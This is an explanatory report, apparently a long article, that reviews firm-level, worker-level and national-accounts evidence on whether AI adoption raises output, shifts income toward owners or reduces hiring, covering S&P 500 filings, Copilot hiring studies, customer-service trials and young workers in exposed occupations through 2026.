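*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* covers 510 companies from 2016 to 2025. The researchers, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extracted the paragraphs about AI from each company's annual filing and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score them from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no sign that the company uses AI, 2 means it is exploring AI, and 3 means it uses AI in particular products or processes. A score of 4 means it uses AI in production and expects financial results, and 5 means AI is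 central to its strategy and built into its operations. In 2025, 11 percent of companies scored 5 and 10 percent scored 4, compared with 5 percent for the two scores combined in 2022. Two thirds of the companies that scored 4 or 5 in 2025 were technology companies.

The table shows how results changed as a company's score rose above 1, after removing permanent differences between companies and changes common to all companies in a year. The study measures staff and revenue per employee in logarithms, which are converted here to percentages. Multiplying the two gives the revenue column.

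| Score | Profit margin, percentage points | Staff | Revenue per employee | Implied revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technology, 2 | −1.7 | −6% | −4% | −10% |
| Non-technology, 3 | −2.7 | −2% | −4% | −6% |
| Non-technology, 4 | +2.4 | −6% | −1% | −7% |
| Non-technology, 5 | +12.6 | +22% | 0% | +22% |
| Technology, 2 | +2.8 | +8% | −7% | 0% |
| Technology, 3 | +2.7 | +11% | −9% | +1% |
| Technology, 4 | +4.3 | +28% | −7% | +19% |
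| Technology, 5 | +5.0 | +44% | −7% | +34% |

Outside technology, profit margins follow a J-curve, lower in the early stages and much higher once AI is deeply integrated. But when the researchers compare companies only with others in the same sector and year, the early dip shrinks and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The gain at the top score remains, at 15 points outside technology and 2.6 points within it.

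The cost of installing AI would lower profit, but it would not obviously lower sales by the 6 to 10 percent shown in the revenue column. The dip may instead occur because companies with weak sales turn to AI to save money. There were also signs of this in the German survey of hiring plans. The researchers suggest that, outside technology, companies with less productive staff may find AI more attractive.

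The 12.6-point gain is too large to accept without question. Typical revenue per employee in the sample is about $560,000, so it would be worth about $70,000 per employee every year. The estimate also relies on only 19 non-technology companies with the top score. Margins in the data range from a loss of more than eight times revenue to a profit of more than four times revenue, so a few unusual years could greatly change the average.

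A few companies strongly affected another of the study's results. Outside technology, deep AI adoption was associated with a lower stock market value relative to assets. The researchers traced much of this to Align Technology, which makes clear dental braces, and the payroll company Paycom. Demand for dental work had weakened and Paycom's growth had slowed just as the two companies were adopting more AI. Leaving them out reduced the estimated drop in value by more than two fifths.

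### Higher margins with no gain in revenue per employee

The researchers find no significant productivity gain, measured by revenue per employee, at any stage of adoption. This does not show that AI raises profit without raising output, partly because the estimate is imprecise. Such a pattern would support the view that income is shifting to capital. For non-technology companies with the top score, the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 7 percent to a rise of about 7 percent. American financial executives' answers implied that AI raised revenue per employee by 0.6 percent in 2025, a gain too small for this study to detect.

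Even if revenue per employee did not change, the higher margin could have several causes. If a company's revenue per employee stays at 100 and its profit per employee rises from 12 to 15, its costs per employee have fallen by 3. The company may have cut pay, which would shift income from workers to owners. It may instead have wasted less material, paid less interest, or bought cheaper services from a supplier, whose staff or owners then earn less. Or it may have produced 5 percent more per employee while cutting prices by about 5 percent, in which case output and profit per employee both rose while revenue per employee stayed the same. Net profit also includes one-off gains, such as Oracle's sale of its stake in Ampere.

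The researchers also find no clear link between AI adoption and capital expenditure, because most companies rent AI and only a handful build data centers. A company can therefore adopt AI deeply without owning much more equipment. Revenue per employee does not subtract the cost of renting AI, whereas value added per employee does.

The staff column shows that the companies that integrated AI most deeply grew their workforces relative to others, contrary to what the layoff headlines suggest. Technology companies grew theirs most. The researchers think the main reason is that large companies tend to adopt AI early. That cannot fully explain the result, because the comparison removes permanent differences in size, so these companies must also have been growing faster as their scores rose. AI could have caused that growth, or growing companies could have invested more in AI. The data end in 2025,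 so they exclude the 2026 layoffs.

### What an AI score can miss

A company's score depends on what it writes about AI, which can differ from how much it uses AI. US law forbids false or misleading statements in annual filings, so inventing AI use is risky, but companies still choose how much to discuss. Apple scored 1 in every year. Block scored 4 in 2016, when it was called Square, and again in 2025, a few months before its mass layoff. Best Buy's score fell from 3 in 2022 to 1 in 2024 and returned to 3 in 2025, probably because the wording of its filings changed and not because it abandoned AI and then adopted it again. Random errors of this kind usually push the estimated effect of AI toward zero.

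The score also mixes using AI with selling it. Amphenol, whose products include connectors and cables for data centers, saw its score rise from 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025. Like Oracle's cloud business, it benefits from other companies' spending on AI, whether or not its own staff use AI. This may explain part of the strong growth among technology companies with high scores.

The researchers checked their scores against two outside sources. Average scores by industry correlated at 0.76 with a Census Bureau survey of AI use, and average scores by sector correlated at 0.87 with business spending on AI recorded by the payments company Ramp. Both checks show the scores rank industries sensibly. But the main results depend on how each company's score changes from year to year, and industry averages cannot show whether those changes are accurate.

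Survey estimates of how many firms use AI depend on how the question is worded. In late April 2026, 19.8 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 10 percent in October 2025. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the rate was 35.3 percent a month earlier. Much of the overall increase came from a change in the question, which had asked about use in producing goods and services and now asks about use in any business function, although adoption had already risen by 4 points in the year before the change. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites a comparison in which the narrower question found 7 percent of firms using AI and the broader one 17 percent. The narrower question would therefore count more than half of the firms that use AI as non-users, which makes users and non-users look more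 alike than they are.

Castellacci also reviewed 44 firm-level studies and found that only four recorded what the firms used AI for. A firm may use AI to answer customers, detect fraud and design products. A single score for AI use averages these uses together, even though they may affect sales and staff in opposite ways.

### Sales and jobs in France

French data show how much it matters what firms use AI for. In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) combined a government survey of technology use with payroll and accounting records. They compared 232 firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 with 636 that did not, and followed both groups from 2014 into the early 2020s. The comparison controls for permanent differences between firms and for changes that affect a whole industry in a given year.

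Employment and sales both rose about 5 percent at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not. Sales per worker therefore hardly changed, as in the American study. Aghion and colleagues interpret the firms' expansion as the productivity effect outweighing displacement. Employment rose on average even in jobs that earlier research had classed as replaceable by AI. In those jobs, it rose where firms used AI in production or computer security but fell slightly where they used it for administration.

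The researchers warn that firms that adopted AI may have had stronger demand for reasons unrelated to AI. Their data also predate generative AI, so the study is weak evidence about systems that write code or answer customers.

The comparison may also overstate growth if adopters take sales from the firms they are compared with. Suppose an adopter and a rival that does not use AI each sell 100. If the adopter takes 2.5 in sales from the rival, it sells 102.5 and the rival sells 97.5. The adopter is about 5 percent ahead, but the two firms still sell 200 in total. The gap would also be about 5 percent if the adopter sold 5 more to new customers and the rival still sold 100. Both cases fit the French result, but only the second adds to the country's output. Better matching makes this problem worse, because the firms most similar to an adopter are often its direct competitors.

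### Productivity and pay across Europe

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) address reverse causality more directly in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*. Their sample has more than 12,000 European firms outside finance and about 800 American ones. In the underlying survey, firms reported whether they used big data analytics and AI, a broader category than generative AI. Among large firms, 45 percent said they did, compared with 24 percent of small ones.

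The researchers matched each European firm with American firms of the same sector and size that were similar in innovation, investment, management and use of outside finance. They used the American firms' AI adoption rate to predict whether the European firm would adopt AI. An unusually good year at a Spanish parts maker cannot cause parts makers in Ohio to adopt AI, so this predictor, which economists call an instrument, avoids that kind of reverse causality.

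By this method, AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent on average. Employment did not change in the short run, and workers at adopting firms earned higher wages. The gains were concentrated in medium and large firms. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* attributes the increase to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment or software. Part of the extra output therefore must pay for that capital, and total factor productivity may have risen by much less than 4 percent.

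If these estimates are right, they are more consistent with AI-driven growth than the headlines are, because output per worker rose without job losses. Income may still have shifted toward owners if real pay at these firms rose by less than 4 percent.

The instrument works only if American adoption is related to a European firm's productivity solely through that firm's own use of AI, which is doubtful. If demand for a product grows on both continents, American firms may adopt more AI while European firms sell more for reasons unrelated to AI. The matching also relies on innovation and management, which affect productivity directly. The researchers control for country, sector, year and finances, but these controls cannot rule out every shared cause.

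### Two opposite results for programmers

Software development should provide a clearer test, because the tool, its users and the date of purchase are all known. GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant that suggests code. Baird, Carpanelli, Xu and Xu found in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* that firms that adopted it were about 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire software engineers in a given month. Entry-level hiring drove the increase. New recruits also listed about 5 percent more skills outside programming, with no drop in coding skills.

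According to Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, the sample covered about 26,000 enterprises between 2018 and 2024. The researchers used a form of difference-in-differences that adjusts for observable differences between adopters and other firms in two ways, only one of which needs to be correct. Neither adjustment accounts for things the data do not record, such as a plan to expand the software team. All four researchers worked for LinkedIn or GitHub, both owned by Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

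Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found the opposite using a method that deals better with such plans. Dillon also works for Microsoft. The study covered 5,425 large companies that already used GitHub's service for managing code. Each company's contract review date was set before the business version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023, and GitHub's sales staff used the review to offer Copilot. Some companies therefore adopted it earlier than others simply because their reviews came sooner.

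A year after the review, Copilot adoption was 19.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, and hiring of technical staff was about 8 percent lower. If the review affected hiring only by leading companies to buy Copilot, the whole drop came from the roughly one fifth of companies that it persuaded to adopt, which implies that technical hiring at those companies fell by 36 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is 3 to 65 percent, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Hiring of junior software engineers fell most, by about 45 percent, while hiring for systems and infrastructure jobs did not clearly change. Hiring of accountants and financial analysts did not respond to the reviews either, so a general cutback at these companies is an unlikely explanation.

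Raymond and Dillon also ran a simple comparison on the same companies and got the opposite result. Companies had 1.8 percent more software engineers after adopting Copilot, relative to companies that had not adopted it. But adopters' engineering teams had already been growing faster, by 15.6 percent between 2021 and 2022, compared with 10.3 percent at the other companies. Controlling for industry and company size made the estimate slightly larger. Selection can therefore make a fall in hiring look like a rise, and standard controls may not reveal it. This is a good reason to doubt the positive result from Baird and colleagues, and some reason for caution about the French one.

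Departures did not rise as hiring fell, and Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in the number of technical staff after a year. Any change would probably have been small. These companies hired about 2.5 percent of their workforce each month, so if technical teams hired at a similar rate, 8 percent less hiring for a whole year would shrink them by only about 2 percent. The people who were not hired may have found work elsewhere, so the result does not measure unemployment. Neither Copilot study measures how much software was produced, so the companies may have produced the same amount with fewer people or more with a team that stopped growing.

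### How the measure decides the answer in finance

In banking and asset management, a single study can reach opposite conclusions depending on which outcome it measures. *From Clerks to Agentic AI* (Yu and Li, 2026) counts words about AI and automation in the annual filings of Bank of America, BNY Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, S&P Global and State Street, adjusted for filing length. It compares changes in these counts with three outcomes, each measured per employee.

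| Result per employee | Change with more AI language (logarithms) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −0.054 | 0.012 |
| Client assets under management | +0.584 | 0.165 |
| Labor expense | +0.011 | 0.022 |

As these firms wrote more about AI, their productivity fell when measured by revenue but rose sharply when measured by the assets they managed for clients. Both can be true if fees fall. An asset manager that manages 100 million dollars per employee and charges 0.50 percent a year earns 500,000 dollars per employee. If assets rise to 120 million and the fee falls to 0.40 percent, it earns 480,000. Each employee now manages 20 percent more money but brings in 4 percent less revenue, and clients get the gain through lower fees.

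Assets under management are also an unreliable measure of output, because they rise with share prices even if nobody does any extra work. Yu and Li remove changes common to all five firms in a year, but a firm whose clients hold more shares still gains more from a rising market.

As firms wrote more about AI, revenue per employee fell while labor expense per employee hardly changed, so pay took up a slightly larger share of revenue. This counts against the view that income is shifting to capital. But with only five firms, none of these estimates can support a conclusion about the industry, and the standard errors are probably too small. Yu and Li call the analysis a pilot and do not claim that AI caused any of the differences.

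### Data that would separate growth from a shift of income

None of these studies measures everything needed to tell whether AI helped a firm produce more or gave its owners a larger share of the income. The most important missing data are each firm's own prices, adjusted for quality. With those instead of an industry price index, researchers could tell whether the French adopters' extra 5 percent in sales came from larger quantities or higher prices.

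Total pay as a share of value added would show how the income was divided. The pay records should separate changes in hourly pay from changes in staff. If a company stops hiring juniors, its average wage rises even if nobody gets a raise, so the higher wages at European adopters could partly reflect a different mix of staff. French payroll and accounting records already contain much of this data, so researchers could compare labor's share of value added at adopters and other firms.

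Data on firms that use AI should include their contractors, because a firm can use AI to replace outside workers without laying anyone off. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites research that found demand for freelance skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, had fallen by 20 to 50 percent. About 40 percent of American programmers work for companies that build software on contract, and the slowdown in programming jobs is greatest at those companies, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. If an insurer adopts AI and cancels a contract with such a company, the insurer's headcount stays the same while the contractor's falls. A study that counts the contractor as a non-adopter would then make AI look good for employment.

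Finally, researchers need to count the sales of rivals, including those that closed. They can do this by comparing whole markets instead of individual firms. Suppose AI spread faster in some markets for reasons unrelated to demand. If total sales, measured at constant prices, were higher in those markets, AI added to output. If total sales did not change and the firms using AI only gained market share, their extra revenue came from competitors.

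## Whether time saved by AI becomes output, pay or job losses

Comparisons of firms look for changes in sales and staff after firms adopt AI, while studies of individual workers measure how much faster people do a task with it. The worker studies often find large gains in speed, but the time saved is neither growth nor a shift of income until somebody uses it.

Suppose AI saves each of the 100 staff at the example firm one hour in a 40-hour week. The firm starts with value added of 70, and the software is free. The hour can go to several places:

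| Use of the saved hour | Value added | Pay | Profit | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 70 | 45 | 25 | 64.3% |
| More output, same pay | 71.8 | 45 | 26.8 | 62.7% |
| More output, pay rises to match | 71.8 | 46.2 | 25.6 | 64.3% |
| Better quality at the old price | 70 | 45 | 25 | 64.3% |
| Breaks and leisure | 70 | 45 | 25 | 64.3% |
| Same output, smaller staff | 70 | 43.9 | 26.1 | 62.7% |

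The labor share falls to 62.7 percent whether the firm produces more at the same pay or produces the same amount with two or three fewer people, but output rises only in the first case. Better quality is also growth, but real output includes it only if statisticians adjust the price index for it. Longer breaks make workers better off, but the accounts don't record that benefit.

No study tracks time saved by AI through to its effects on output, pay and jobs. Experiments measure how much work people finish and sometimes how good it is, but most end before the employer changes pay or staffing. Surveys measure how much time people think they save. Payroll records show pay, hours and headcount, but not what workers produced.

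### Customer service and retail

The best-known early result comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a software company that gave its support agents an AI assistant in stages. They compared agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and novices about 36 percent more, according to Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*. The most experienced agents gained little.

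The number of problems support agents solve per hour is close to a measure of real output. But the number of problems to solve depends on customers, and better support does not increase it. If requests stay the same, a 15 percent gain lets 87 agents do the work of 100, or lets 100 agents answer sooner. Time saved in customer support is therefore more likely to lead to a smaller staff or better service than to extra sales.

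*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at quality. The researchers worked with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, which employs two of them. The company randomly gave some of its chat agents an assistant that diagnosed a customer's problem and drafted a solution, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and received better ratings. Customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days, so the assistant saved time without noticeably changing how often problems were solved.

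Among the fifth of Alibaba's agents with the highest earlier ratings, ratings fell with the assistant and more customers came back for help. Agents handle several chats at once, and these top performers spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant. Chats per hour alone would not have shown this drop in quality.

Few trials measure sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomized trials at a large online shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two consulted for it. Sales effects ranged from nothing detectable in advertising to a 16.3 percent rise from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. Better search and AI-written product descriptions each raised sales by 2 to 3 percent.

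These trials avoid the price problem in most company data because the platform kept prices the same for both groups. Higher spending therefore meant that people bought more, and returns did not rise. The largest gain did not come from saved time, because shoppers in the comparison group had no live help before buying. The chatbot added a service that no employee had been providing, so sales grew without displacing workers.

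The four AI uses with positive effects added about $5 a year per customer. Fang and colleagues could not see what the same shoppers spent elsewhere, so some of that money may have come from other shops. They acknowledge that competition could cancel part of the gain once every retailer has the same tools.

### Software developers

AI slowed down experienced open-source developers in an early 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to make them faster.

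METR (2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4 percent less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it.

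Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, so the true saving is 22 percent. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5 percent. For this reason, METR thinks its later estimates probably understate the gain. The estimates are also uncertain because participants were paid less and because it is hard to record hours when a developer runs several AI agents at once.

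The early slowdown is now a historical result about the tools of early 2025. It still shows that self-reports can be unreliable, because the developers believed the tools had sped them up.

### Why a faster task need not raise sales

A task is usually one step in a longer process. Suppose a software company takes ten weeks to release a feature, with three spent on programming and seven on design, review and testing. If AI halves the programming time, the whole process takes 15 percent less time. The gain may be smaller if another step is already at full capacity. If programmers go from 40 changes a week to 60 but reviewers can check only 40, the company still releases 40 a week and the other 20 wait for review.

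Time saved can also overstate the gain from AI, because people take on different tasks when AI makes them faster. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of ten. If the researcher would have spent that hour making a simple chart without AI, the gain is the difference in value between the dashboard and the chart, rather than nine hours of work. METR (2026) tried to account for this in a survey of 349 technical workers by asking how much more value they created with AI, separately from how much faster they worked.

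The difference between time saved on tasks and the overall productivity gain matters most for heavy users of AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined how seven of its own technical staff used a coding agent in January 2026. It estimated that they would have needed 1.5 to 13 times as long to do the same tasks without the agent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain, partly because the staff would not have done all of those tasks without AI.

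Even extra output that reaches customers may not raise sales, as the support desk example shows. Cho and colleagues argue that speeding up some tasks with AI does little for an organization's results if the organization values work that AI does not help with. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not estimate how common this is. But it helps explain why AI can raise productivity by 15 percent or more in a trial while most firms in surveys report no effect on productivity.

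### How much of the time reaches pay

A national survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming provides the most regular American figures on time saved. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that the share of work hours people said they saved rose from 1.6 percent in late 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The share of hours in which they used AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and 39.2 percent of employed adults had used it for work in the previous week.

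The 2.2 percent in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* is an average over all workers that counts people who did not use AI as saving nothing. If users work about the same hours as everyone else, they save 5.6 percent of their time, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Even if workers really saved every hour they reported and all of that time became output, the increase in time saved since late 2024 would have added only about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

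*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) examines the pay of Danish workers who use AI chatbots. It links a late-2024 survey of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots affect heavily, including software development, customer support, accounting and teaching. The study compares chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

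After ChatGPT's launch, the earnings and hours of chatbot users and non-users moved together, and the study rules out an average effect larger than 2 percent. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9 percent more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. An earlier version of the study appeared in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

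The limit of 2 percent is less strict than it sounds, because the time savings were also small. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, put them at about 3 percent of users' work time, based on the two Danish papers. The records rule out a proportional 3 percent rise in earnings but not a 2 percent rise, so up to two thirds of the saving could have reached pay undetected. The workers' own answers suggest much less. Nearly 98 percent of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, and the average reported gain was between 0 and 0.5 percent, at most a sixth of the time saved.

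Users put most of the saved time back into work. In a survey question that allowed more than one answer, 85 percent said they spent it on other tasks, about 30 percent on more of the same task, and fewer than 10 percent on longer breaks. Some of that work existed only because of AI. Checking AI output and handling ethics and compliance made up 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks, and many teachers reported spending time detecting homework that students had written with AI. Output does not rise if one person saves an hour by writing with a chatbot and another spends an hour checking whether a chatbot was used.

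Chatbot users were more likely than others to change occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. There were too few of them to raise the average. People who change occupation often do so for better pay, so the figure doesn't measure how much AI raised their earnings.

Flat pay in the study does not prove that employers kept the gain. The study's data on company revenue stop in 2022, so nobody knows whether the saved hours produced anything that customers paid for. If the saved hours raised output per hour by 3 percent while real pay stayed the same, labor's share fell by about 3 percent of its earlier level. But there was little gain for anyone to keep if workers spent those hours on checking, meetings and slightly better documents.

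### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI may already be reducing employment is for people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for one in six American workers. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, then tracked employment by age. They revised the paper in August 2026 with data through June.

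They find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 percent in the data for July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that since November 2022, employment of young people has fallen about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and risen about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations has therefore fallen about 19 percent relative to the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This does not mean that 19 percent of the exposed jobs disappeared, because almost half of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations.

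Critics have offered other explanations, including the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023. When companies stop expanding, people who have not yet been hired suffer first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for how strongly interest rates affect different jobs, and that it has kept widening long after rates peaked. Rates can affect hiring with a delay, but a three-year delay is hard to believe. A Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker, which Meng and Chen summarize, uses government records and finds a 12.4 percent decline for workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of this to monetary policy, which would leave a decline of at least 9 percent unexplained.

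Pandemic over-hiring at technology companies is another possible cause, but the gap persists when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. They also find that by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later decline took them below it.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and companies could hardly have replaced many people with it within months. Yet SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, dates the start of similar declines in other American and British studies to 2022. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) notes that some of the trends in Tucker's data may also predate ChatGPT. In a February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the decline becomes statistically visible only in 2024 when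 they remove changes in each firm's overall hiring, which fits AI much better. But they have since found that these firm-adjusted estimates depend heavily on technical choices, which weakens their reply.

The researchers also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they compare young people with similar education, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive. Still, the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, and they affect young workers far more than experienced ones. This combination favors a role for AI, because high interest rates alone would not obviously produce it.

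Early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Even the largest effect their data allow would explain only 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in the share of early-career workers. Employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they already used it, and this comparison would not detect that. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before much of the widening in the United States. Raymond and Dillon, by contrast, found that American companies hired fewer junior engineers after adopting Copilot.

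### How much job loss the null results allow

Many studies find no effect on employment. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) found little sign that job postings had fallen more for occupations exposed to AI than for others since ChatGPT's release. Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites work by Johnston and Makridis that associates a sector's exposure to AI with higher employment. In a survey of businesses in the New York region, Liberty Street Economics (2026) found that layoffs were uncommon and that firms mostly responded to AI by retraining staff, though some had cut hiring and others had added workers. St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that AI was so far helping firms in the bank's region produce more with their existing staff.

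A study that finds no effect is informative only if it could have detected one. Meng and Chen test this by asking what would have happened if employers had turned every hour that AI saved into lower employment, which they call full conversion. They first released their paper in March 2026 and revised it substantially in November.

American workers report saving about 36 minutes for every 100 minutes they work with AI. If all the time saved became job losses, an occupation that used AI for 10 percentage points more of its work time than another would see its employment fall by about 3.6 percent relative to the other. Meng and Chen used the government's monthly household survey to re-estimate a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research center at Yale. Employment in the occupations more exposed to AI had grown about 1 percent more than in the others, but the confidence interval ran from a relative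 fall of about 5 percent to a rise of nearly 8 percent. Adjusted for how much the two groups use AI, the data exclude only declines larger than about 3.9 percent for each 10 points of AI use, so they can't rule out a 3.6 percent fall.

The null result is compatible with employers having converted every saved hour into fewer jobs, because 3.9 is more than 3.6. A second comparison, based on work by Chandar, gives a limit of 4.5 percent against a benchmark of 3.5 percent. With 2.2 percent of work hours saved, converting all of them into job cuts would eliminate about 3.5 million jobs in a workforce of about 160 million. That is roughly 25 times the cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026.

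This does not show that any such loss happened. The best estimate is that exposed occupations grew slightly faster, and the same interval allows for sizable job gains. The result also depends on assumptions, above all that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. Meng and Chen chose several details after seeing results, and the margin is small. One version of the calculation excluded full conversion with 499 simulated samples but not with almost two million. But if workers overstate the time they save, the benchmark falls and the data are even less able to exclude full conversion.

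The Danish data are more precise because they show which workplaces encouraged AI use. Encouragement raised the share of workers who had used chatbots by about 35 percentage points. If each user saved 3 percent of work time, those workplaces saved about 1 percent of their hours. The data rule out a loss of early-career jobs larger than about 0.36 percent of staff, so at most about a third of the saved time led to early-career job losses. This assumes that workers who used chatbots because of the encouragement saved as much time as other users.

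A null result for whole occupations is also compatible with a large decline among young workers. Early-career workers hold about 8 percent of jobs in the Danish data. If their share were the same in exposed American occupations, a 19 percent shortfall in their employment would lower total employment in those occupations by about 1.5 percent, well within the range that Meng and Chen could not exclude.

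Comparing occupations also misses changes within jobs. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analyzed 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. From late 2023, advertised work contained fewer tasks that AI could do. About 52 percent of that decline came from firms advertising different jobs, and 39 percent from firms changing the tasks within similar jobs. For example, an employer could rewrite a junior analyst's job around checking AI output without changing the number of analysts.

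### Why fewer hires can matter more than layoffs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, and little of it from people losing or leaving jobs. Hiring less can shrink a workforce quickly. Suppose a fifth of a firm's 100 staff leave each year and the firm normally replaces all 20. If it hires only ten a year, it has 90 staff after one year, 82 after two and about 76 after three. The first-year reduction is the same as if the firm had dismissed ten people, but it pays no severance and the reduction doesn't appear in counts of layoff announcements.

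The effect on income is also easy to miss, because everyone at the firm keeps the same job and pay while the total pay bill and labor's share of the firm's value added fall. The people who lose income are those the firm would otherwise have hired. Whether the economy gains depends on what they do instead. Employment of young people has grown in occupations less exposed to AI, so many may have found other work. If so, the country gets their output there as well as the output AI now helps produce. If they are unemployed, or in jobs that make poorer use of their skills, some or all of that gain disappears. Payroll records count the jobs in each occupation but cannot show where a person who was not hired would have worked.

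Cutting entry-level jobs may also raise productivity now at the expense of future output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has fallen among young workers in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and risen among experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Experienced workers gained much of that knowledge as juniors. A company that stops hiring beginners saves their pay and the time colleagues would have spent training them, so its profit and revenue per employee rise immediately. Years later, it has fewer experienced workers to draw on, and so do other employers who would have hired the people it trained. Unless AI can do the experienced work by then, some of today's measured productivity gain comes from training fewer people.

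## What national accounts show about growth and who receives it

National accounts add up output and income across the whole economy, so they include groups that studies of firms and workers can miss, such as rivals that lost sales, contractors whose contracts ended and graduates who found work elsewhere. But they cannot isolate AI's effect, because nobody can observe the same economy without AI, and the American economy in 2026 also had rising oil prices, new tariffs and slower hiring.

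### Output and output per hour

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, so output was about 1.1 percent higher than in the second quarter. Real gross domestic income, which is estimated from different data, grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent. The close match makes it less likely that an error in one set of data explains the strong growth.

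Output per hour is a better indicator of whether the economy needs fewer people to produce the same amount. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in nonfarm business rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6 percent for the third quarter alone, but single quarters vary too much to reveal a trend.

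Both productivity figures came out before BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. If all the extra output came from nonfarm business, which makes up about three quarters of the economy, and hours worked are not revised, productivity growth over the year will be closer to 2.4 percent.

Neither 2.1 nor 2.4 percent is unusual for American productivity growth, which has averaged a little over 2 percent a year since 1947. Growth of 2.1 percent is at the low end of the range over the past two years, but higher than the roughly 1.5 percent a year between the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

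### Building data centers and using AI

AI raises GDP when companies build data centers, and again if people who use the finished systems produce more. Only the second gain fits the claim that companies can grow with fewer people, because building data centers can raise GDP even if the software turns out to be useless.

Investment contributed to growth in the third quarter, but imports, which are subtracted in calculating GDP, also rose. Suppose a company spends 100 on a data center, 60 on imported servers and 40 on American construction, cabling and cooling equipment. Investment rises by 100, imports rise by 60, and GDP rises by 40.

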